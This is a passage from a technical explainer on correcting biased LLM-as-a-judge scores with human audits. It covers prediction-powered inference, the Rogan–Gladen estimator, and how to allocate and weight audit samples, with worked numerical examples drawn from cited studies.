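and the standard error, its square root, is 0.030. The 95% interval is 0.63 ± 1.96 × 0.030, or about 0.57 to 0.69. If the developer has promised an average true quality of at least 0.65, the raw average of 0.72 would seem to settle the matter. The corrected interval contains 0.65, so the developer can't yet tell whether the chatbot meets the standard.

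Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the audits. Having the judge score a million answers would leave the interval the same to two decimal places. To narrow it, the developer needs more audits. Ignoring the tiny first term, the number required for a half-width h is

n = (1.96 × standard deviation of the residuals / h)²

A half-width of 0.02 takes about 864 audits, or about 920 if we count the first term. Without the judge, the developer would use the standard deviation of the expert labels in the same formula. If that is 0.48, because the experts graded most answers near 0 or 1, the same precision takes about 2,213 labels. Using the judge therefore means the experts grade about 1,300 fewer answers, even though its scores are 0.09 too high on average.

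A developer interested only in these 10,000 answers needs fewer audits, about 796, or 1,812 labels without the judge. The number is lower because the judge has scored every answer, which removes the first term, and because 864 audits would cover almost 9% of the batch.

These calculations need the standard deviation of the residuals before the main round of audits, so the developer has to guess it or run a small pilot. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this kind of planning.

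Comparing two chatbots takes more audits. With 100 audits of each and the same standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference in quality is about ±0.083. If the developer knew that both had the same offset, no audits would be necessary and the interval would be about ±0.007. Good agreement between the judge and people does not justify assuming this. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores often showed differences that did not exist. On rating scales, for most measures of agreement, this risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an accurate judge has little noise, so even a small difference between its offsets for two systems looks statistically significant.

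### Giving the judge's scores a weight

The same estimate can be written another way:

estimated quality = average label + (average score of all answers − average score of audited answers)

Suppose the 100 audited answers have an average label of 0.65 and an average score of 0.74. The judge's average score for the whole batch is 0.72, so the audited answers seem to be slightly better than the batch overall, and we lower our estimate of the batch's average label from 0.65 to 0.63.

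This adjustment helps only if the scores are related to quality. If they were pure noise with the same spread, the variance of the residuals would be 0.25² + 0.48², and a half-width of 0.02 would take about 2,813 audits, 600 more than with no judge.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with poor judges by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimated quality = average label + λ × (average score of all answers − average score of audited answers)

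With λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge, and with λ = 1, this is the difference estimator. Any λ chosen in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, because the two average scores are equal in expectation. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

λ = Cov(label, score) / ((1 + n/N) Var(score))

The developer estimates the covariance from the audited answers. For a useless judge it is near zero, and so is the weight.

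Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, point out that, apart from the factor 1 + n/N, this is the slope of the regression line that predicts labels from scores. They therefore object to treating λ as a dial between 0 and 1. The example shows why. The three standard deviations imply a covariance of 0.101, since

0.30² = 0.25² + 0.48² − 2 × 0.101

and the best λ is about 1.6. The experts' grades are mostly near 0 or 1, while the judge's scores crowd towards the middle, so a difference of 0.10 in score goes with a difference of about 0.16 in label. Weighting the adjustment by 1.6 changes the estimate from 0.63 to 0.62 and reduces the audits for a half-width of 0.02 from 864 to about 631. Eyre and Madras note that an existing open-source implementation cuts λ off at 1, which would give up this gain.

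### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight, and N much larger than n, the variance becomes

var(label) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between labels and scores. Each audit then does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge.

| Correlation of scores with labels | Labels that one audit replaces | Audits for a half-width of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,213 |
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 2,014 |
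| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1,660 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 1,129 |
| 0.845 (the example) | 3.5 | 631 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 216 |

Because correlation ignores the offset, a judge with a large offset can save as many labels as one with none. The saving grows slowly as the correlation rises from zero, and a judge with a correlation of 0.50 reduces the experts' work by only a quarter. Arawjo recommends using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not using one if ρ² is below 0.2.

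How often a judge agrees with the audit labels is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are correct and the judge passes 95% of answers at random, it agrees with the labels on 90.5% of answers and has no offset. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so it saves no labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, turn this into a general limit for evaluating the strongest models. They consider outputs that are either right or wrong, and a judge that passes or fails each one. They first show that with randomly chosen audits, no unbiased estimator based on the labels and verdicts has a smaller variance than the one with the best λ. No such estimator can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if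 the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are, so in that case the judge can at best halve the number of labels.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge's verdict is wrong on 100 of its answers. The judge is most informative if it catches all 100 wrong answers and makes its own 100 mistakes by failing correct ones. Even then, only half of the 200 answers it fails are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44, so each audit replaces 1.8 labels. If the judge instead made its 100 mistakes by passing the wrong answers, it would pass every answer and save no labels.

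The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so a judge weaker than the model will make at least as many mistakes as the model does. The saving can be larger where checking is much easier than answering, or where a developer can train a specialised evaluator. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could in theory reduce the number of audits needed by a factor of four. The 3.5-fold saving in the earlier example is consistent with this, because a judge can easily outperform a chatbot with an average quality of 0.63.

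Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on real data, with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, it was always below two. Replacing the judge's verdict with its probability that an answer was correct increased the saving a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the saving then slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, but not for models about as strong as the judge or stronger. Judges and the models they evaluate are both far stronger today, but the proof depends only on which of the two makes more mistakes.

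### PRECISE: estimating the quality of search results

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied prediction-powered inference to search engines at Amazon to estimate Precision@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant to a query. People label each result separately, but the estimate is an average over queries. The judge therefore gives a probability that each result is relevant, and the method averages these probabilities to get the expected precision for each query. If the first four results have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected Precision@4 is 0.6. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the chatbot, with queries in place of answers.

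*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a test on ESCI, a public set of shopping queries. People labelled the results for 30 queries, and Claude 3 models judged 60,000 more.

| Data | Standard error of Precision@4 | Equivalent number of human-labelled queries | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 human-labelled queries | 4.45 | 30 | – |
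| The same, plus Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | about 40 | $79 |
| The same, plus Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | about 48 | $946 |

The third column comes from squaring the ratio of the standard errors. Sonnet's judgments made each label worth about 1.6 labels, a useful but modest gain for 60,000 judged queries. Most of those queries were unnecessary, since Divekar found that 3,000 gave nearly the same standard error. This fits the variance formula, because the first term is already small when there are a hundred times as many judged queries as audits. At the same price per query, judging 3,000 with Sonnet would have cost about $47.

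Divekar also describes a commercial trial. The method ranked three versions of a search system using 8,400 judgments and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. An A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers, confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by 4.07%. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the A/B test checked only the order of the versions. The judge's raw scores could not separate the versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that inflated all three similarly, but an identical bias would have cancelled out of the comparison, so the judge must also have compressed the differences or overrated some versions more than others.

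### What goes wrong with very few audits

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors assumes that the average residual is roughly normally distributed and that the audits estimate the residuals' spread well. Both assumptions can fail in small samples. Suppose a judge scores 95% of answers perfectly and overrates the other 5% by 0.8, giving an offset of 0.04. With 15 audits, there is a 46% chance of including none of the overrated answers. Every audited residual is then zero, so the formula gives an offset of zero and a standard error of zero. With 100 audits, the chance of missing all the overrated answers is 0.6%.

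Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the same data repeatedly, do not solve the problem, because a rare error missing from the sample is also missing from every resample. Arawjo tested many kinds of interval in simulations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. His software, evalstats, doesn't report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. He says this cutoff is only loosely based on the simulations, and 15 audits would be far too few in the example above.

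Estimating the weight λ from the same few labels adds a second source of error. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic state that their method always improves on labels alone, but their proof applies as the number of labels grows large. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes small samples and finds that, for normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of judge scores, tuning λ beats labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2).

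| Audits | Minimum correlation, all labels used for both tasks | Minimum correlation, labels split in two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A good judge easily exceeds these thresholds, so the loss in precision matters mainly when the judge is weak or the developer doesn't know how good it is. Using every label for both tasks also tends to make the calculated interval too narrow and can slightly bias the estimate, because the developer picks the λ that makes the variance look smallest in this particular sample. The last column is for cross-fitting, in which the developer estimates λ on one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, but each λ is estimated from only half as many labels.

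Eyre and Madras suggest shrinking λ towards zero instead, by adding a penalty to the variance in its denominator. They tested this by estimating how often language models refused requests, using more than 50,000 pairs of prompts and answers. For each sample size, they drew 350 small samples of labels. With very few labels, the ordinary tuned weight could give larger errors than using the labels alone, and shrinking it produced steadier estimates.

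A developer who has only 20 audits can also avoid the tuning problem by fixing λ beforehand, either at 1 or at a value from an earlier batch. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the evaluator is biased. A poorly chosen value still makes the interval wider.

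## What changes when the judge only passes or fails an output?

When a judge only passes or fails answers, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The offset is then the share of answers wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed, so it depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on how often the judge gets each kind wrong.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two rates describe a pass/fail judge. Its sensitivity (se) is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and its specificity (sp) is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. For example, suppose that 4,000 of the developer's 10,000 answers are truly good, and that the judge is the one Lee and colleagues simulated, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

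| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Truly bad | 1,800 | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| All answers | 5,400 | 4,600 | 10,000 |

The judge passes 54% of the answers, although only 40% deserve it. For any true pass rate t, the observed pass rate p is

p = se × t + (1 − sp)(1 − t)

The first term counts the good answers that pass, and the second counts the bad ones that slip through. Solving for t gives

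t = (p + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here it gives (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.40, the true rate.

### Why the offset moves when the error rates do not

Subtracting t from p gives the offset:

offset = (1 − sp) − t(2 − se − sp)

For this judge, that is 0.30 − 0.40t.

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Offset |
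|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

At a true rate of 0.75, the judge still gets 15% of the answers wrong, but it wrongly fails 750 and wrongly passes 750, so the errors cancel. A judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items are in a catalogue, came fairly close to this balance. It made 8 wrong passes and 16 wrong fails, which together lowered the overall rate by only 0.04.

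Because the judge's offset changes with the true pass rate, it distorts comparisons. If a weak chatbot has a true pass rate of 0.40 and a strong one 0.70, the judge reports 0.54 and 0.72, so the gap appears as 0.18 instead of 0.30. The judge multiplies every true gap by se + sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, their ranking stays the same, but small improvements become harder to detect. This may also explain part of the finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, since a judge can do both with the same error rates for every model.

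An offset measured on one system is therefore a poor correction for another. If the developer measured +0.14 on the weak chatbot and subtracted it from the strong one's 0.72, the result would be 0.58. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the same error rates, gives the correct 0.70.

Real judges can have large offsets for this reason. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check three small models' answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The judge passed 88% to 94% of the correct answers and 32% to 43% of the incorrect ones. Only 30% to 33% of the answers were correct, so the judge had many more chances to pass an incorrect answer than to fail a correct one, and it passed 52% to 57% of answers overall. (One table in the paper lists 21% of answers as correct for all three models, apparently a misprint, since this doesn't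 fit the error rates.) The judge also ranked the three models in reverse order, because its error rates differed between them.

### When the correction breaks down

If se + sp = 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often. A judge that passes 60% of each will report 0.60 whatever the true rate is. The Rogan–Gladen formula then divides by zero, and no number of verdicts can identify the true rate. If the sum is below 1, the judge is worse than chance, but the formula still works because the pass rate falls as the true rate rises.

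Near this point, small errors become large ones. With J = 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 0.20 in the estimate. The developer must also estimate se and sp from audits, and their errors grow in the same way. If the judge has checked N answers, and there are n₁ audits of truly good answers and n₀ of truly bad ones, the approximate variance is

[ p(1 − p)/N + t² se(1 − se)/n₁ + (1 − t)² sp(1 − sp)/n₀ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

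In the example, with N = 10,000 and 100 audits of each kind, the 95% interval is about 0.40 ± 0.099. If the developer treated the estimated error rates as exact, the second and third terms would disappear and the interval would be ±0.016, about a sixth as wide as it should be. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, because most of the answers are bad and the judge is worse at recognising bad answers than good ones.

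The next table shows how the interval widens as the judge gets worse, for a true rate of 0.50 and the same numbers of verdicts and audits.

| Sensitivity and specificity (equal) | Youden's J | 95% interval, Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±0.035 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±0.053 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±0.094 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±0.161 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±0.343 |

Lee and colleagues build their interval from this variance, with an adjustment for small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the audits of each kind, so that a judge with no errors in 10 audits does not count as perfect. They also limit the interval to the range 0 to 1. In their simulation, with 1,000 answers and 200 audits, the interval contained the true rate in close to 95% of runs at every true rate they tried. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six older chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a site where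 users vote between two answers. These intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

In one reported case, about 200 audits give an interval narrower than 0.1, but this is a poor guide for planning. The estimated true rate in that case is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At a true rate of 0.50, the same formula gives a width of about 0.18.

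Resampling is another way to account for sampling error in the audits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In audits, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity within their sampling error.

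When an audit includes very few items of one class, the estimate is unreliable even with an interval. For the film catalogue MovieLens, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue, so the estimated specificity could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The same difficulty arises when a judge uses more than two grades. Lee and colleagues extend the correction by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. With six grades, this means 30 separate error rates. In a simulation with 200 audits, the judge gave too many middling grades. It reported 312 "weak accepts" when the true number was 250. The correction reduced the count to 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs as the raw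 one.

### How many good and bad outputs to audit

The variance formula also shows how to divide the audits. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are close to 1:

n₀ / n₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − sp)/(1 − se))

The developer starts with a small pilot, such as 10 audits of each kind, to roughly estimate se and sp, then uses the rule to divide the remaining audits. In the example, the rule would split 200 audits into 119 of bad answers and 81 of good ones. The interval would be ±0.095, compared with ±0.099 for an equal split.

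This is a small gain, and a random sample would achieve it anyway, since about 120 of 200 random answers would be bad. The rule is most useful for a developer who already has many labelled answers. Otherwise, the developer doesn't know which answers are bad until experts have graded them. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates. If the developer audited mostly failed answers, most of the good answers in the audit would be ones the judge had wrongly failed, so its sensitivity would look too low.

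### When the audited set has a different share of good outputs

Developers often reuse old audits, or assemble a set with extra bad answers to learn how the judge fails. The share of good answers in the audits then differs from the share in the new batch. Lee and colleagues simulated this with the same judge, a true rate of 0.50 in the new batch, and audited sets in which 25% to 75% of the answers were good. The table shows what each method would estimate on average in that set-up.

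| Method | 25% of audited answers good | 50% good | 75% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label, ignoring the judge | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Difference estimator | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only Rogan–Gladen stays correct, because it calculates sensitivity from the good answers alone and specificity from the bad answers alone. The other methods assume that the audited answers resemble the new batch. Tuning the weight makes the estimate worse here because the tuned estimate relies more on the average audit label.

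Landesberg and Narayan tested this claim with their data, although they favour their curve-fitting method. About 51% of the answers in the test data were good. When they changed the share of good answers in the audited set, Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. The curve-fitting estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the audited answers were good and 0.14 too high when 70% were. Without such a shift, curve fitting needed far fewer labels for the same precision.

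Rogan–Gladen's advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity on the audited answers and the new batch. These rates can differ even if the judge is unchanged. For example, if the audited bad answers contain crude mistakes, the judge might fail 90% of them but only 70% of the subtler bad answers in the new batch. The formula then turns the observed pass rate of 0.54 into (0.54 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.55, which is slightly further from the true rate of 0.40 than the raw rate was. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had to make a similar assumption because its audits included no pairs of comments from two human reviewers. It assumed that the judge's error rates also applied to those pairs, and it calls this assumption plausible but untested.

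### Is the correction better than ignoring the judge?

A developer with 200 random audits could ignore the judge and report the average audit label. In the running example, this gives an interval of ±0.068, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives ±0.094 even with 10,000 judge verdicts. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds so much uncertainty that the developer would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

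Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen can beat labels alone only when both exceed about 0.854, whatever the true rate. When both are 0.90, it does so for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83. Outside that range, nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad, so a few labels give a precise average.

They placed seven judges on this scale, including Claude Opus 4.6, using Chatbot Arena votes on comparisons with the old chatbot Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came closer. These votes are hard to predict because they partly reflect each user's taste, so even an excellent judge will often disagree with them. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

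The added noise can also make a ranking less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates ranked the six chatbots correctly in 86% of random splits of the data, and the corrected rates did so in only 46%. When audits made up 40% of the data instead of 10%, the correction raised the share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%. It also helped with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raising the share from 0% to 37%.

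### Comparison with prediction-powered inference

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare Rogan–Gladen with prediction-powered inference, assuming the audits are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. They prove that in large samples, even the plain difference estimator is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen for any judge better than chance, and that the two are equally precise only if the judge is perfect. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight is more precise still, which agrees with the limit Dorner and colleagues proved.

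These are the intervals in the running example, with a true rate of 0.40, 10,000 verdicts and a separate random sample of 200 audits:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.094 |
| Labels alone | ±0.068 |
| Difference estimator | ±0.063 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.055 |

Rogan–Gladen uses the audits only to estimate how often the judge errs. When the audits are a random sample, the share of good outputs among them is also direct evidence about the true rate, but Rogan–Gladen ignores it. This makes the method less precise here, but it is also why Rogan–Gladen was the only method that still worked in the previous table, where that share was misleading. The two papers agree on the mathematics but assume different kinds of audit. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the share of good outputs to future work.

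They also ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. When both were 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight.

The gap was smaller but still large on real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged between 414 and 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, and a random 10% of the votes served as audits. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, so they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. The tuned method's intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

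Even that result gives little reason to use these judges. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The benefit was similarly small when von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 GPT-4o-mini verdicts to 200 human labels. The interval for the share of correct answers narrowed by 8%, from 0.125 to 0.115, close to the reduction of about 9% that theory predicts from the judge's error rates in that test.

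### Placing bounds on the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood estimates t, se and sp together, whereas Rogan–Gladen estimates the error rates first and then plugs them into a formula. Each audited answer falls in one of the four inner cells of the two-by-two table, and each unaudited answer is a pass or a fail, which gives six counts in all. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make these counts most probable. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples, maximum likelihood is exactly as precise as prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

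With few audits, however, the estimated error rates can move to implausible values to fit the unaudited verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting each estimated rate to its 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability given the audits and treating all values as equally likely beforehand. If the judge wrongly passed 6 of 20 bad answers, for example, its estimated rate of wrong passes would have to stay between about 0.21 and 0.43. The interval narrows as audits accumulate.

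If the developer knew se and sp exactly, the interval in the running example would shrink from ±0.055 to ±0.016. But a wrong value causes a bias that more data cannot remove. If the developer fixed specificity at 0.75 when it was 0.70, the estimate would be almost 0.05 too high. With fewer than about 70 audits, this would still give a smaller typical error than estimating the rates freely, because the free estimate varies so much. With more audits, the free estimate would be better.

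Shen and colleagues prove their results for fixed values like these. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover the ranges they recommend, which come from the same audits the method uses, so the evidence for those ranges is experimental. With Llama models as judges, they estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often the old chatbot Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. Using the ranges reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference, which is roughly the improvement from adding 10 labels to 100.

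A second version divides the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates in each. A judge is often more accurate when it is confident, and a single pair of error rates ignores that difference. This version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and slightly over 30% on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Both versions assume that the audited and unaudited outputs come from the same population, so unlike Rogan–Gladen, they are not protected when the proportion of good answers differs between the two.

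### Choosing a method

If the developer can audit a random sample of the outputs in question, prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight is the best default. It is more precise than Rogan–Gladen and doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same for every kind of answer. The plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* makes a slightly weaker claim, that this approach is more reliable "often, though not always". With only a few dozen random audits, bounded error rates are worth trying, especially if the judge reports a useful level of confidence.

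Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the audits come from a different set of answers, such as an earlier batch or a deliberate mix of good and bad ones. Fiedler points out that the error rates it uses describe the judge, so a developer can reuse them for other systems if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. The correction in prediction-powered inference is specific to the system that produced the audited answers. To evaluate 20 chatbots with 200 audits each, a developer would need 4,000 labels for prediction-powered inference, but could use one set of 200 for Rogan–Gladen. The saving is worthwhile only if the judge is accurate, and any error in the estimated rates would affect all 20 results.

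## How should audits be drawn and graded?

The estimates so far assumed that every answer was equally likely to be audited and that the experts' grades matched true quality. In practice, developers audit some kinds of answer more than others, and experts have biases of their own. Unequal chances of an audit do no harm if the developer knows and corrects for them. Bias in the experts' grades is more serious, because more audits by the same experts won't reveal it.

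### Weighting each audit by its chance

Suppose the developer audits each answer with some probability π, which can differ between answers. Then

estimated offset = (1/N) × sum of (residual / π) over the audited answers

where N counts all the answers, audited or not. An answer with a 1% chance turns up in one of every hundred samples the developer might draw, and it then counts a hundred times, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any set of probabilities, as long as the developer knows them and none is zero. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine it with a model's predictions and show that with equal probabilities it becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference.

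The judge from the earlier example overrates plain answers by 0.02 and formatted ones by 0.18, and there are 5,000 answers of each kind. If the developer audits 20 plain answers and 80 formatted ones, the unweighted average residual is 0.148, above the true offset of 0.10. Weighting each audited answer by the inverse of its chance of being drawn corrects this. Each plain answer had a 20/5,000 chance, so its weight is 250, and each formatted one had an 80/5,000 chance, so its weight is 62.5. The weighted sum is 20 × 250 × 0.02 + 80 × 62.5 × 0.18 = 1,000, and dividing by the 10,000 answers gives 0.10.

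If the developer had audited no plain answers, weighting could not correct for the omission, because the audits would not show how the judge treats such answers. The developer should also record each answer's selection probability when drawing the sample, since these probabilities are hard to reconstruct later.

### More audits where residuals vary most

The developer in this example used stratified sampling, which means dividing the answers into groups (strata) and drawing a set number at random from each. The variance of the estimated offset is then

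sum over groups of (group's share of all answers)² × var(residual in the group) / audits in the group

Suppose 8,000 of the answers are easy to judge, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in their residuals. The other 2,000 contain long calculations, on which the judge is close to guessing, and their residuals have a standard deviation of 0.60. With 100 audits, the developer could divide them in several ways:

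| Audits of easy answers | Audits of hard answers | Standard error of the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.040 |

The best division, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its residuals. Here both products are 1,200, so each group gets 50 audits. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from 156 audits divided in proportion to group size. But putting too many audits on the hard answers, as in the last row, gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the groups, because only 10 audits then represent the other 8,000 answers.

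### The LongDS-Bench audit

Auditing equal numbers of passes and fails is a common form of stratification, but its results are easy to misread. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long data analyses, with 2,225 questions in 68 tasks. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. To check the judge, human annotators reviewed 225 answers it had passed and 225 it had failed. They rejected 22 of the passes and accepted 9 of the fails, agreeing with the judge on 93.1% of the 450 answers.

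The raw tally has 13 more wrong passes than wrong fails among 450 answers, an offset of +2.9 points. This matches the offset of the full set only if the judge passes half of all answers. If it passes 3,000 out of 10,000, each of the 225 audited passes represents 13.3 answers and each of the 225 audited fails represents 31.1. The 22 wrong passes then represent about 293 answers and the 9 wrong fails 280, so the errors almost cancel.

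| Judge's pass rate | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 2.0% | +2.9 points |
| 30% | 2.9% | 2.8% | +0.1 points |
| 20% | 2.0% | 3.2% | −1.2 points |

The same audit result can therefore come from a generous, balanced or harsh judge. (The paper's text gives 225 passes and 225 fails, but its results table adds up to 229 and 221. With those totals, each offset is about 0.1 points lower.) The judge's sensitivity, the share of human-accepted answers that it passes, must also be weighted. It is 96% in the raw tally but 85% after weighting for a judge pass rate of 20%.

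The five agents' actual scores ranged from 32% to 48% and averaged 41%. At a 41% pass rate, the offset is +1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.2, so the judge could be either generous or harsh overall. Weighting by verdict is only a partial correction, because the researchers also balanced the sample by subject and agent. Sports, for example, supplied a sixth of the audited answers but only 3 of the 68 tasks. A full correction would need the error counts for each combination of subject, agent and verdict.

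### Choosing audits by the judge's uncertainty

The developer can give each answer its own chance of being audited instead of using a few groups. Zrnic and Candès derive the best rule for the weighted estimator: make the chance proportional to the expected size of the residual (strictly, the square root of its expected square). Nobody knows that size before the audit, so they train a second model on past labels to predict it. For right-or-wrong labels, they use the predicting model's probability p that the label is positive and make the chance proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p). This quantity is 1 when the model is most uncertain (p = 0.5) and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1.

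A confident mistake by the rule can then badly distort the estimate. Suppose the developer can afford 100 audits, and the rule gives one of the 10,000 answers a chance of 0.001. If that answer is audited and its residual is 0.50, it alone adds 0.50/0.001/10,000 = 0.05 to the estimated offset. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with a uniform one. If each answer's chance is the average of the rule's chance and the uniform rate of 0.01, no chance falls below 0.005, and the same audit adds at most 0.01. The mixture also limits the harm from a useless rule, which can at most roughly double the variance that comes from auditing.

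Their rule for right-or-wrong labels looks too aggressive even when p is accurate. If the model predicts the likelier label, the expected squared error is min(p, 1 − p), and the best audit probability is proportional to the square root of that error. A prediction with 99% confidence should then be about a seventh as likely to be audited as one with 50% confidence, but the rule makes it a fiftieth as likely.

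On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, they report needing over 80% fewer labels in some cases than a method that uses labels alone. Only part of that saving comes from choosing which items to label, and the rest comes from the model's predictions.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested how much the choice of sampling rule matters. They reran the public code on one of the original datasets, a survey from after the 2020 US election, and changed only the share of the uniform rule in the mixture. The uniform rule alone gave slightly narrower intervals than the original mixture, in which its share was one half. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and a synthetic dataset, the uniform rule was about as good as the mixture or slightly better.

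Sfyraki and Wang also prove that if the chance of an audit can't depend on the current item, the best policy approaches the highest constant rate the budget allows. Such a policy can't direct audits towards difficult items, so it can only use the full budget. This doesn't contradict Zrnic and Candès, whose rule depends on the current item. Sfyraki and Wang suggest that poor uncertainty estimates may not fully explain their experimental results, but their proof can't settle this because it doesn't cover rules that use such estimates. Both their policy and the mixture beat a constant rate with a model that was never updated on the new labels. Since their policy also soon settles on a constant rate, its advantage probably came from updating the model.

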